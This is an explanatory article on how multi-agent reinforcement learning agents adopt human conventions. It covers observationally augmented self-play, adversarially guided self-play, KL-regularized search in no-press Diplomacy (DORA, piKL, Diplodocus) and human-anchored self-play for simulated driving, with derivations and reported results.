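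Whether this helps depends on how players respond to partial conformity. To describe this, Lerer and Peysakhovich call a policy π weakly closer to a target policy A than π′ is if, in every state, π does either what π′ does or what A does. They write this as π ≿_A π′. A two-player game has Markov strategic complements if, for every equilibrium (A₁, A₂),

πᵢ ≿ π′ᵢ with respect to Aᵢ implies BR(πᵢ) ≿ BR(π′ᵢ) with respect to A₋ᵢ,

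where BR is the best response. In other words, when one player moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response does too. The term comes from economics, where it describes firms whose sales support each other, such as a carmaker and a company that sells car-washing products.

Their theorem applies to games that have this property and in which best-response dynamics always converge. In these games, any starting point that led to the demonstrated equilibrium without the data still leads there with the data. There is also at least one state that, when included in the data, makes that equilibrium's basin strictly larger.

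To prove the first part, we compare a starting policy that reaches equilibrium A after some number of best responses with a copy that has the recorded actions written in. The copy is weakly closer to A than the original and, by the definition above, remains so after each round of best responses. When the original reaches A, the copy must be weakly closer to A than A itself, so it must equal A.

For the second part, we start with a policy outside the basin and change its actions to those of A, one state at a time. The policy ends up equal to A, which is inside the basin, so one of the changes must move it into the basin. Training from the policy just before that change fails without data but succeeds if the data include the state that was changed. By the argument of the first part, further recordings can't push the policy out again.

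The theorem doesn't show which state is decisive or how much the basin grows, so a developer might record many states and miss the one that matters. Its main condition can also fail in language games. Suppose a speaker uses one of two words to send a listener to a red or a blue landmark. In the group's code, word 1 means red and word 2 means blue, but the speaker starts with the opposite code. One recording corrects the speaker's word for red, so the speaker now uses word 1 for both landmarks. If the listener gains 1 point for going to the right landmark, loses 2 for the wrong one and gets 0 for staying put, its best response to word 1 is to stay put. The listener wouldn't stay put under either code, so the speaker has moved closer to the group's code but the listener hasn't.

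### Observationally augmented self-play

A neural network can't simply overwrite its action in one state, because changing its weights also changes what it does in other states. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore add the recordings to the training objective, a method they call observationally augmented self-play. Each agent i learns to maximise

Jᵢ(π) + λ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎∈Dᵢ log πᵢ(a | s),

where Jᵢ is its expected reward while the other agents learn alongside it, and λ is the weight on matching the data. The first term is ordinary self-play and the second is behavioural cloning.

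The road-side game shows how the two interact. Suppose both drivers keep right with the same probability p, and each has N recordings of people keeping right. If the policy computes p from an adjustable parameter θ as 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), the gradient that drives learning is

(1 − p) × [p(2p − 1) + λN].

Without data, the bracket is negative when p is below one half and positive above it, which gives the two equal basins. With λN = 0.1, the boundary falls to about 0.36, so drivers learn to keep right from more starting points. But learning that starts below the boundary settles at p = 0.14 instead of 0. The drivers then mostly keep left but sometimes keep right to fit the data, and this mixture is not an equilibrium of the original game. Once λN exceeds 1/8, for which one recording is enough if λ = 1, the bracket is positive for every p and drivers learn to keep right from every starting point.

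Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that reducing λ to zero during training would remove false equilibria like the one at 0.14. In their experiments they kept λ at 1, and the agents still learned policies that worked with their partners. The correction used by Shcherbinin and colleagues also shifts the point where learning settles. In their stag hunt, 41.25% of runs reached joint hunting with a constant correction and 42.50% when it faded out, a difference well within the noise. In some later work on Diplomacy and driving, researchers deliberately keep a permanent penalty for departing from human behaviour.

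Another option is to train a clone and then continue with self-play alone, which is closer to the initialisation in the theorem. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tests this in language games. It worked well in a simple game about naming the properties of objects, where the agents learned some of the words from data and then matched the remaining words to the remaining meanings through self-play. Starting with self-play and then training on data failed because the agents had already invented a complete code, and correcting a few of its words left different words with the same meaning.

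In a harder game, where agents used English captions to pick out a photograph from ten, self-play partly undid what the agents had learned from the data. Alternating between self-play and supervised learning did much better than cloning followed by self-play. Lowe and colleagues found that scores on English usually fell after each round of self-play and recovered after the next round of supervised learning. Initial training on the data was therefore not enough to keep the agents speaking English, which supports keeping the recordings in the objective during training.

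### The three experiments

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in a traffic game, a language game and the stag hunt on a grid. In each case they trained a group of agents, recorded some of its play, trained a new agent with those recordings, and placed it with the original group.

The traffic game had 10 agents, each of which could see only its own goal and nearby agents. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, a penalty of 5 for hitting another agent and a penalty of 0.1 for hitting a wall. Agents tended to learn never to move when the full collision penalty applied from the start, so the researchers raised it gradually over the first half of training. In 20 runs of ordinary self-play, two incompatible conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right.

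With the new method, an agent learned the convention of the group it would join from 20 observations, two for each agent. Its reward approached that of agents that had trained together. An agent trained only to imitate the same 20 observations drove badly. The new method needed the recordings only to distinguish between two conventions, since the agent could learn everything else about driving through self-play, such as how to reach a goal and avoid a wall.

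In the language game, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, which had to move to the goal. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and more complicated codes are possible. Agents from separate self-play runs almost never shared a code, so they performed poorly together.

Cloning was enough for the speaker, which only had to match three landmarks with three symbols. If the goals in the recordings were random, it would take five or six observations on average to cover all three landmarks. The listener also had to learn how to move from wherever it was to the right landmark. Its clones failed badly, and with fewer than 1,024 observations they scored too low to appear on the published graph. Observationally augmented self-play needed far fewer observations, because the agent could practise moving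 in the simulator and use the recordings to learn what the symbols meant.

The stag hunt was a harder test because self-play never produced the convention that the new agent had to learn. To create partners that hunted, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 40 replicates under different payoffs, with nothing for plants and 0.1 for stepping on the stag alone. They then trained new agents under the original payoffs, with recordings of the hunters.

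With a moderate amount of data, the new agents often learned to hunt and earned almost as much reward as two hunters who had trained together. Pairs trained together by ordinary self-play always foraged and earned less. Cloning alone again performed poorly. Because of the recordings, agents met hunting partners often enough in training that hunting was the better choice, and self-play could then improve how they hunted.

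### Adding recordings of actions alone

Recordings that pair a person's action with the state they acted in can be hard to collect, because they have to include whatever the person was responding to. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) gives the example of a French driver in England, who can see that everyone keeps left but doesn't know what each driver sees or where they are going. The paper's method, adversarially guided self-play, combines a few paired recordings with a larger set of actions recorded without their states.

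The method adds a third term to the objective. A second network, the adversary, learns to distinguish the group's recorded actions from those of the agent in training. The new term rewards the agent when the adversary misclassifies its actions as the group's, so the agent learns to use each action about as often as the group does.

This can rule out many policies. With 10 equally likely states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies. If the group uses each action half the time, 252 of them match its frequencies. If it uses one action 90% of the time, only 10 do, and if it always keeps left, only one does. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's language game, unpaired symbols would reveal which three symbols the group uses, reducing the 6,840 possible codes to six. One example pairing a symbol with its landmark would leave two codes, and a second, for a different landmark, would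 leave only one.

The experiments followed a similar pattern. In one, a speaker could see where another agent stood and had to guide it to a target using messages of 128 numbers each. With zero or one paired example, the adversary could not match messages to positions. Tucker and colleagues found that with two, three or four examples, their method did significantly better than both cloning and observationally augmented self-play.

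They also tested it on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits and on a game in which three agents must each pull the right lever. In each of the three domains, the method did as well with some number of paired examples as the others did with twice that number. But it used much more data in total, including 4,096 unpaired messages in the speaker experiment.

Too few unpaired recordings can make the result worse than having none. If the set contains only one action, the adversary pushes the agent to use that action everywhere, whether or not it works. Tucker and colleagues saw this problem in early development and note that it is easy to detect, because the agent's self-play score falls while the agent fools the adversary. They fixed it by collecting more unpaired data and giving the adversary less weight.

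### When the assumptions fail

All of these methods assume that the group's behaviour is an equilibrium of the game in the simulator, but people don't always behave that way. Suppose drivers often slow down to let others out of a side road, and the simulator's reward counts only their own travel time and collisions. Slowing down is then not a best response, so no basin leads to it. With a constant λ, an agent may keep the habit in situations like those in the recordings. Fading λ to zero protects against false equilibria, but self-play will then remove this habit and others that the reward omits.

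The recordings must also come from a single convention. Suppose each driver in the road-side game has n recordings of people keeping left and n of people keeping right, with nothing to indicate where they come from. The gradient becomes (2p − 1) × [p(1 − p) − λn]. If λn is greater than 1/4, learning always ends at p = 1/2, where each driver picks a side by coin toss. At λ = 1, one recording of each kind is enough. With a small enough λ, self-play settles on one side, but the seed decides which, as it would without any data.

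People may also follow more than one convention. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of a new cook in a professional kitchen, who can fit in with how the team works or suggest a better division of tasks. The suggestion works only if the other cooks have the necessary skills. An agent that has learned only the recorded convention will never suggest another. Sriraman and colleagues train their agent with some partners that know only one convention and others that can adapt to several, so that it learns to find out what a partner can do. In their tests, this worked better than existing methods when partners could follow several conventions.

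Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their agents only with artificial partners. In the traffic and language games, the partners' conventions had come from self-play, so another self-play run could in principle have found them by chance. A human convention may be much harder for self-play to reach. Sriraman and colleagues warn that the conventions people favour may differ substantially from those common among trained agents. The stag hunt partly answers this concern, though its hunters were also trained agents, and Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs to produce them.

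Cornelisse and colleagues provide some evidence from driving. Adding 30 minutes of human data to self-play cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, though this result is only for human replay, where the other cars cannot react.

*Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2022) tested both methods with people recruited online. In one task, participants saw a handwritten digit and chose which of five points on a plane would lead the network to identify it correctly. They succeeded 68% of the time with networks trained by the adversarial method, 26% with observationally augmented self-play, and 33% with networks trained without any recordings of a code. Guessing would give 20%. Each measured rate comes from only 50 to 80 answers, and the adversarial method had no such advantage when the task was to tell odd digits from even ones.

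The task also differed from joining a group of people who have their own convention. The researchers had designed the code, arranging the digits like the keys of a telephone, and they showed participants examples of how the network used it. Although the network had learned a convention meant for people, the participants were also learning that convention from the network.

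## Keeping self-play close to human behaviour: the evidence from Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which players need help from their rivals to do well. Researchers have trained agents with and without data from human games and tested them against people. These experiments show on a large scale whether self-play finds the human convention and what is needed to keep an agent following it.

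### Orders that have to match

The board is a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each turn, players secretly write an order for each of their units, then all reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region, help carry an army across water, or support another unit's hold or move, even if that unit belongs to another player. In the full game, players negotiate between turns. This section concerns no-press Diplomacy, a variant in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their orders.

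A unit that attacks alone can't dislodge a defender. Suppose France and Germany each have an army next to a region that a third player holds with one army. If France attacks and Germany supports the attack, France takes the region. If both attack, they are equally strong and both fail. If both order support, neither attacks and nothing happens. To take the region, one has to attack and the other has to support it, just as exactly one of the two drivers at a junction has to go. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out that each way of matching an order with its support may be a stable equilibrium, and that such equilibria can be incompatible.

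If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of the number of centres it holds, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The scores add up to 1, so players of equal ability average one seventh, or 14.3%, and one player's gain is a loss to the others as a group, as in chess. But the proof that all equilibria are compatible requires exactly two players. With seven, two players can gain at the expense of a third, but only if they coordinate.

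### Training without human data

Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play from random starting networks. A player can have more than 10²⁰ legal actions on a turn, where an action is a full set of orders, so the agent can't consider them all. During training, it repeats four steps on each turn:

1. A policy network proposes up to 50 promising actions for each player.
2. The algorithm changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in these actions, and adds the changed version to the list if it would do better.
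3. It computes an approximate equilibrium among the listed actions, using a value network to estimate how good each resulting position is for each player.
4. The players act according to this equilibrium. The policy network learns to propose its actions, and the value network learns to predict its value.

Nothing in these steps favours the equilibrium that people use.

In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, it doesn't matter which equilibrium an agent learns, because all equilibria are compatible. Bakhtin and colleagues invited top players of this version to play DORA, and five did, including the one ranked first on a popular Diplomacy site. DORA scored 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and did well as France, which is considered the harder side.

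The researchers trained a separate DORA agent for the seven-player game and ran matches that put one copy of an agent against six copies of another. One opponent was SearchBot, an earlier agent that uses networks trained on human games and looks one turn ahead for an equilibrium. Another started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

| Agent playing alone | Six opponents | Score of the lone agent |
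|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-initialised agent | 0.5% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-initialised agent | 2.2% |

### A different equilibrium or weak play

Poor play in the seven-player game could explain DORA's 11.0% among SearchBots, but not why SearchBot also scores below 14.3% among copies of DORA. If the agents differed only in skill, the stronger one would score above 14.3% among copies of the weaker. The two DORA runs, which differed only in their random seed, also each score below 14.3% among copies of the other.

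The human-initialised agent can play the game well, since it scores 36.3% among SearchBots. Yet it scores only 3.2% among DORAs, not much more than SearchBot does, and DORA scores even less among human-initialised agents. Each agent does well in the population it trained with and badly in the other, as one would expect if they had learned incompatible conventions.

Weak play probably explains part of DORA's result too. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent from scratch without the step that searches for better actions, and it scored 3.5% among SearchBots. Brief further training with that step raised its score to 8.0%. The step searches for actions that earn more against the agent's own copies, so the improvement suggests that the agent had been missing good moves, not that it had moved closer to human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues also gave the seven-player agent smaller networks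 than the two-player one to save computing.

It is also uncertain whether DORA reached an equilibrium. Even the two-player agent that beat top humans lost 90.5% of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it. Bakhtin and colleagues ran this test only in the two-player game, so the Nash gap of the seven-player agent is unknown. The seven-player DORA's value network also learned only from games among DORAs. Games against six SearchBots may reach positions that were rare in its training, where its estimates are poor. In that case, DORA would do badly among SearchBots even if its conventions had not formed an exact equilibrium.

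A simple ranking of the agents by skill can't explain the scores, but the scores don't distinguish incompatible conventions from unfamiliarity with how the other agents play. Bakhtin and colleagues describe their results as consistent with DORA converging "roughly" to an equilibrium very different from the human one, and the evidence supports little more than that.

### Drift after a human start

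Starting self-play from a clone of human play should be enough to reach the human equilibrium if the clone lies in that equilibrium's basin of attraction. In Diplomacy, starting from such a clone helps, but further training undoes some of the benefit.

The human-initialised agent in the table had trained for only 50,000 updates. After 300,000 updates, its score had fallen from 36.3% to 28.4% among six SearchBots, and from 45.6% to 35.9% among six copies of DipNet, a pure clone of human play. Its scores fell even though a fixed human policy had proposed the actions it chose from in all its training games. When Bakhtin and colleagues let the proposals change with training as well, the agent scored only 20.5% among SearchBots after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

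In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues tracked this drift with two measures: an agent's score against six copies of HedgeBot, a search agent based on human data, and how often the agent's most probable order matched the one a person had chosen in about 630 games held out of training. An agent that started from human networks and then trained by ordinary self-play moved away from human play as training went on, as did a retrained DORA. Both ended far behind an agent that was also penalised for departing from human play.

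*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured how well the earlier agents predicted human orders. The most probable order from DORA, which had never seen human data, matched the human one 29.1% of the time. The human-initialised agent's matched 37.8% of the time, only 8.7 points more, even though that agent had started from human data and kept the human proposals.

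Self-play can move a clone of human Diplomacy players away from human conventions because the clone does not start at an equilibrium. People make mistakes and the clone adds its own, so there are always changes that earn more against the clone's current policy. All seven players are copies and change together, so they lose no reward from a new way of matching orders once they all use it, and they have no incentive to return to the old one. This is probably also how the agents of Lowe and colleagues lost their English during self-play.

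### Penalising departures from human play

Jacob and colleagues proposed a method called piKL, which penalises an agent for departing from a human anchor, a policy cloned from human data. If τ is the anchor, player i no longer maximises its expected reward uᵢ alone, but

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to actions that are unlikely under the anchor. The weight λ sets the strength of this KL penalty.

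Observationally augmented self-play also rewards agreement with human data, but only in the recorded states. The KL penalty applies in every state, because the anchor, a policy cloned from human play, assigns a probability to every action in every state. In states unlike any in the recordings, however, the penalty pulls the agent towards the clone's extrapolation, which may differ from human play.

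To find the best policy under the penalty, suppose that action a earns Q(a) on average against the other players' current policies. The player chooses probabilities to maximise

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must not help. This requires Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) to be the same for every action, which gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

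The player starts from the human probabilities and shifts probability towards actions that earn more. If one action earns 0.1 more than another, setting λ = 0.1 multiplies the human odds of choosing it over the other by about 2.7. Setting λ = 0.01 multiplies those odds by about 22,000, so the human probabilities hardly matter.

The other players are adjusting their policies too, so piKL repeats the calculation many times. It builds on hedge, a standard algorithm for approximating an equilibrium. On each iteration t, all players sample an action, and Qᵗ⁻¹(a) is the average reward that action a would have earned against the others' samples so far. Early averages are unreliable, so hedge adds a bonus for randomness, −κ Σₐ π(a) log π(a), with a weight κ that shrinks over time. Repeating the argument above with this extra term gives the update rule

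πᵗ(a) ∝ exp[(Qᵗ⁻¹(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κₜ₋₁ + λ)].

As κ approaches zero, this becomes the earlier formula. With λ = 0 it is ordinary hedge, and with a very large λ the player follows the anchor.

Jacob and colleagues prove that the divergence between the average policy and the anchor is eventually at most D*/λ, where D* is an upper bound on the player's possible rewards. This limits how far a player can move from human play, but in a coordination game the limit can be loose enough to allow another convention.

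### How strong the anchor has to be

The road-side game shows how this can happen. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from the Diplomacy research.

Suppose people keep right, and an imperfect clone of them keeps right 95% of the time. Two drivers train by self-play with this clone as their anchor, and each keeps left with probability p. Keeping left then earns 2p − 1 more than keeping right. Under the formula for the best policy, an equilibrium in which both drivers use the same p must satisfy

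log(p/(1 − p)) = (2p − 1)/λ + log(0.05/0.95) = (2p − 1)/λ − 2.94.

The number of solutions depends on λ:

| λ | p when drivers settle on the right | Boundary between the basins | p when drivers settle on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | below 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 0.15 | below 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | below 0.001 | none | none |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | none | none |

A weak anchor makes the human convention more likely but doesn't guarantee it. At λ = 0.1, drivers end up on the left if they start with p above 0.69, compared with 0.5 without the penalty. They then keep left 99.9% of the time, although the anchor gives keeping left a probability of only 5%. The left-driving equilibrium disappears when λ reaches about 0.156, where it merges with the boundary between the two outcomes at p ≈ 0.91. For any larger λ, drivers keep right wherever they start.

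The general bound on the divergence is less informative in this game. Rewards are at most 1, and the policy of always keeping left has a divergence of 3.0 from the anchor, so the bound excludes this policy only when λ is above one third.

The threshold also depends on how strongly the anchor favours one side. If the clone keeps right 99% of the time, the left-driving equilibrium disappears at λ ≈ 0.12. If the recordings are evenly split between left and right, the penalty acts like the entropy bonus discussed earlier, with the same threshold of 1/2.

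The threshold is also proportional to the payoffs. To remove the left-driving equilibrium, λ would have to exceed 1.56 if matching were worth 10 instead of 1, but 0.0016 would be enough if it were worth 0.01. For a given λ, the penalty is therefore least reliable at preserving the conventions where a mismatch reduces the payoff most. In Diplomacy, final scores lie between 0 and 1, and one pair of matching orders usually changes them only slightly, so even a small λ could preserve many of the game's conventions.

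Setting λ high to be safe makes the agent copy people's mistakes as well as their conventions. Jacob and colleagues measured this effect in Diplomacy by placing one piKL agent among six copies of its anchor. They used networks trained on human games and, at this stage, applied the penalty only when the agent searched for a move during play.

| λ | Score among six clones |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
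| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0 (ordinary hedge) | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as the clone and played better, but scored less than half as much as the agent without a penalty. With a milder penalty, λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders better than the unpenalised agent and also scored higher, perhaps because an agent surrounded by human-like players scores more when it predicts them accurately.

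Results in chess and Go were similar. Search that was kept moderately close to a human policy beat the imitation policy alone in almost nine games out of ten. It also predicted human moves slightly better, since people plan ahead too. Researchers have since kept agents close to human policies in simulated driving, and Jacob and colleagues also tested this approach in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

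### Modelling others with one λ and playing with another

A stronger anchor makes an agent better at predicting people but worse at playing the game. In piKL, all players use the same λ, so the developer has to compromise. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues avoid this with DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which replaces the single λ with a probability distribution. On each iteration, every player draws a λ from this distribution and uses it in the update rule.

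Each value of λ represents a type of player. A player with a high λ follows human habits closely, and one with a low λ departs from them whenever another action is worth more. If an action is worth 0.05 less than the alternative, the odds that a player with λ = 0.1 chooses it over the alternative are 61% of the anchor's odds, while for a player with λ = 0.01 they are less than 1%. A mixture of the two types allows for occasional human moves that are worth less than the alternative, without assuming that everyone makes them all the time.

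After computing this equilibrium, the agent chooses its own action using a low λ. The other players don't know which type the agent is, so their predicted behaviour doesn't change. The agent therefore plays close to a best response to a population of human-like players.

In the road-side game, suppose the agent computes the equilibrium with λ = 0.2 for both drivers. In the only solution, both keep right more than 99.9% of the time, so keeping right is the agent's best response however low its own λ is. With λ = 0.01 for both drivers, driving on the left would also have been an equilibrium. Modelling others with a high λ therefore selects the human convention, and the agent can then play with a low λ to recover the lost performance. A distribution of λ that includes low values selects the human convention less reliably, because some of the modelled players can still follow the other one.

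Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not taking the simpler approach of computing a best response to the clone itself. The clone makes serious blunders more often than people do, so the agent would learn to count on mistakes that people rarely make. The agent's value network would also misjudge positions, such as some defensive lines, that are safe only if everyone plays accurately.

Diplodocus was trained with DORA's procedure, but with DiL-piKL replacing the original method for computing an equilibrium on each turn. The anchor was a clone trained on about 46,000 online games, using only moves by the top half of rated players, and it stayed fixed throughout training. The agents' networks also started from human data. The two versions of Diplodocus used different values of λ during training, 0.01 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-High and 0.0001 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low.

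In play, both versions modelled every player with λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1 and chose their own actions with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn, they used higher values, including 0.01 for their own actions, to make their openings more varied and closer to those of people.

Using DiL-piKL only during play made little difference to an agent whose networks were trained only on human data. It helped much more when the networks had also been trained using DiL-piKL. The penalty has to affect the value network's estimates, which depend on how the game is likely to continue.

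### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous, and the people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The agents were the two versions of Diplodocus, a retrained DORA, and BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to the human clone. Each played 50 games. The ranking below covers the 43 participants who played at least five games and uses Elo ratings, which account for the starting country and the strength of the opponents.

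| Participant | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Best-ranked person | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are standard errors, and they are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The four-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error. The tournament is therefore good evidence that human data helps an agent play with people, but it doesn't show that the KL penalty works better than a best response to a clone.

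BRBot and DORA had similar training procedures, but BRBot started from human data and trained with partners that behaved like people. It scored ten points more than DORA in games with real people. This suggests that much of DORA's poor performance came from the partners it trained with, rather than from a general inability of the method to learn the game.

The difference between Diplodocus and BRBot was clearer in games among artificial agents. When Bakhtin and colleagues drew the players in each game from a mixed population, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA, all with standard errors of about one point. However, five of the eight baseline agents in that population used DiL-piKL, which may have favoured an agent trained to expect such players.

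Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to review seven games played by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One considered Diplodocus-Low very weak.

The experts' comments on DORA suggest both mismatched conventions and weak play. One expert wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what people were likely to do, citing a game in which it repeatedly appeared to count on Russia not attacking. Another found that it made "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone", which a difference in conventions would not explain.

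BRBot tried to cooperate, but often in ways that made no sense to people. The experts described support orders that seemed random, and some that invited other players to take BRBot's own centres. An agent trained against a clone can learn to give such orders because the clone reacts in ways that help the agent, but people may react differently.

One expert praised Diplodocus-High for matching its supports to people's moves and for using supports as signals, as people do. The same expert noticed that the agent often kept proposing an alliance after another player had declined it, instead of looking for a different ally. The agent's anchor describes how people play on average, and following average conventions did not make it good at adapting to a particular person who wanted something else.

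## Driving agents in traffic simulation

Researchers have far more recordings of driving than of Diplomacy, and mismatched conventions on the road show up as collisions. Testing agents among real drivers is dangerous, so the studies below rely on simulation. The other simulated drivers are copies of the agent, recordings of people or simple programs, and each choice affects what the results can show about conventions.

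### Simulators and tests

Most of these studies use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains about 500,000 nine-second training scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. A simulator takes the road layout and every vehicle's starting position from each recording, and sets each vehicle's goal to its last recorded position. Agents choose a movement several times a second, using numbers that describe their own speed and size, nearby vehicles and nearby pieces of road. They don't see camera images.

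These scenes contain part of the human convention. A car that starts in the right-hand lane, with a goal further along it, has little reason to cross to the other side within nine seconds. Tests on such scenes therefore reveal little about which side of the road agents would choose, though they can reveal more about who gives way, how much room cars leave and how fast they drive.

Cornelisse and colleagues test their policies in self-play, in human replay (where the other road users repeat their recorded paths), and among rule-based drivers. These drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead.

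The formula sets a driver's acceleration to

a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²],

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap the driver considers safe. The exponent δ is usually 4. On an open road the driver speeds up until v reaches v₀, and the driver brakes when s falls below s\*. These drivers react to the tested car, unlike the replayed ones, but the formula has no rule about who goes first at a junction.

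Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front of the tested car and the tested car was moving towards it. This excludes cases where a replayed car hits the tested car from behind.

### Early results with a human anchor

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the idea of a human anchor to driving. They note that copies of an agent trained together may learn to drive closer to each other than people would find comfortable, because each copy can rely on the others to behave as it does.

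Human-Regularized PPO builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A policy was first trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving from 200 scenes. Agents then trained by self-play in the same scenes, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. They received a reward of 1 for reaching their goal and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The table gives results for 10,000 new scenes.

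| Policy | Collisions with copies | Collisions in replay | Goals reached in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with the anchor | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Training in replay with the anchor | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% |

Without the anchor, agents collided three times as often with replayed human drivers as with copies of themselves. The anchor roughly halved their collisions in replay. This only matched the clone's collision rate, but the anchored agents reached their goals much more often than the clone did. Agents trained in replay collided less. The abstract's figures of 93% success and 3% collisions come from self-play in the training scenes, the easiest of these tests.

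All of these agents were poor drivers by later standards. The simulator ran at about 2,000 steps per second, which limited training to 140 million steps in 200 scenes. It was therefore unclear whether driving among people required human data or just more training.

### Reward terms in place of human data

By contrast, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used no human driving data and trained agents on 1.6 billion km of driving in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Their reward has nine terms. Agents gain reward for reaching goals, making progress and keeping to their lane, and lose it for colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly, reversing, running red lights and taking time.

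The lane term includes a preference for the designated direction of travel, so the developers supplied the convention about which side to drive on. They also trained on mirrored versions of their maps. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy had to follow the lane direction instead of always keeping to one side. It later did well on nuPlan, a benchmark with recordings from countries with left-hand traffic and countries with right-hand traffic.

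The weights on most terms varied at random between agents, which produced cautious drivers, drivers who ran red lights and a few who drove against the traffic. Agents could not see each other's weights. Up to 5% of agents occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. An agent in such traffic can't count on others to give way, so it has to watch what they do. This should make it less dependent on any one convention.

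The policy beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks without training on any of them. In 44,097 Waymo scenes it had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five. The other vehicles in that test followed recorded paths, but a version of the Intelligent Driver Model set their speeds, although the paper describes them as recorded human drivers. These vehicles brake for a car ahead even if that car has gone out of turn. The result is therefore strong evidence that the policy is safe in this traffic, but much weaker evidence that it takes turns correctly.

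Sisask and colleagues used a similar approach for their policy in Tartu, with a network a tenth of the size and much less training. It scored 29 out of 100 on a benchmark where GIGAFLOW scored 93. Some of its failures look like mismatched expectations. When it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, both cars would brake, and then neither would clear the road. In 64 scenes with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, it stopped for the pedestrian in 14%, drove behind them in 71% and in front of them in 15%. Driving behind a pedestrian avoids a collision, but it isn't what drivers are expected to do.

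More reward terms could correct some of this behaviour. Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross, but they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a stop line. They therefore propose adding human data, which can include examples of yielding without anyone having to define it. Cornelisse and colleagues object more broadly that designing rewards by hand is laborious and specific to one domain, citing GIGAFLOW and *Heterogeneous self-play for realistic highway traffic simulation*, by Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), as examples.

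### A large imitation model as the anchor

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) anchored self-play to a large imitation model trained on recorded Waymo traffic. The anchor takes the whole scene as input, while the policy being trained takes only its surroundings. Besides the KL penalty, they tried rewarding each action a by log τ(a), where τ(a) is the probability the anchor assigns to a.

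The realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge runs from 0 to 1 and compares simulated with recorded traffic on nine features, including speed, acceleration, distance to other road users and position on the road. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, self-play anchored to a small clone 0.716, and self-play anchored to the large model 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766, but it was about 50 times larger than the anchored policy and ran at about a tenth of the speed.

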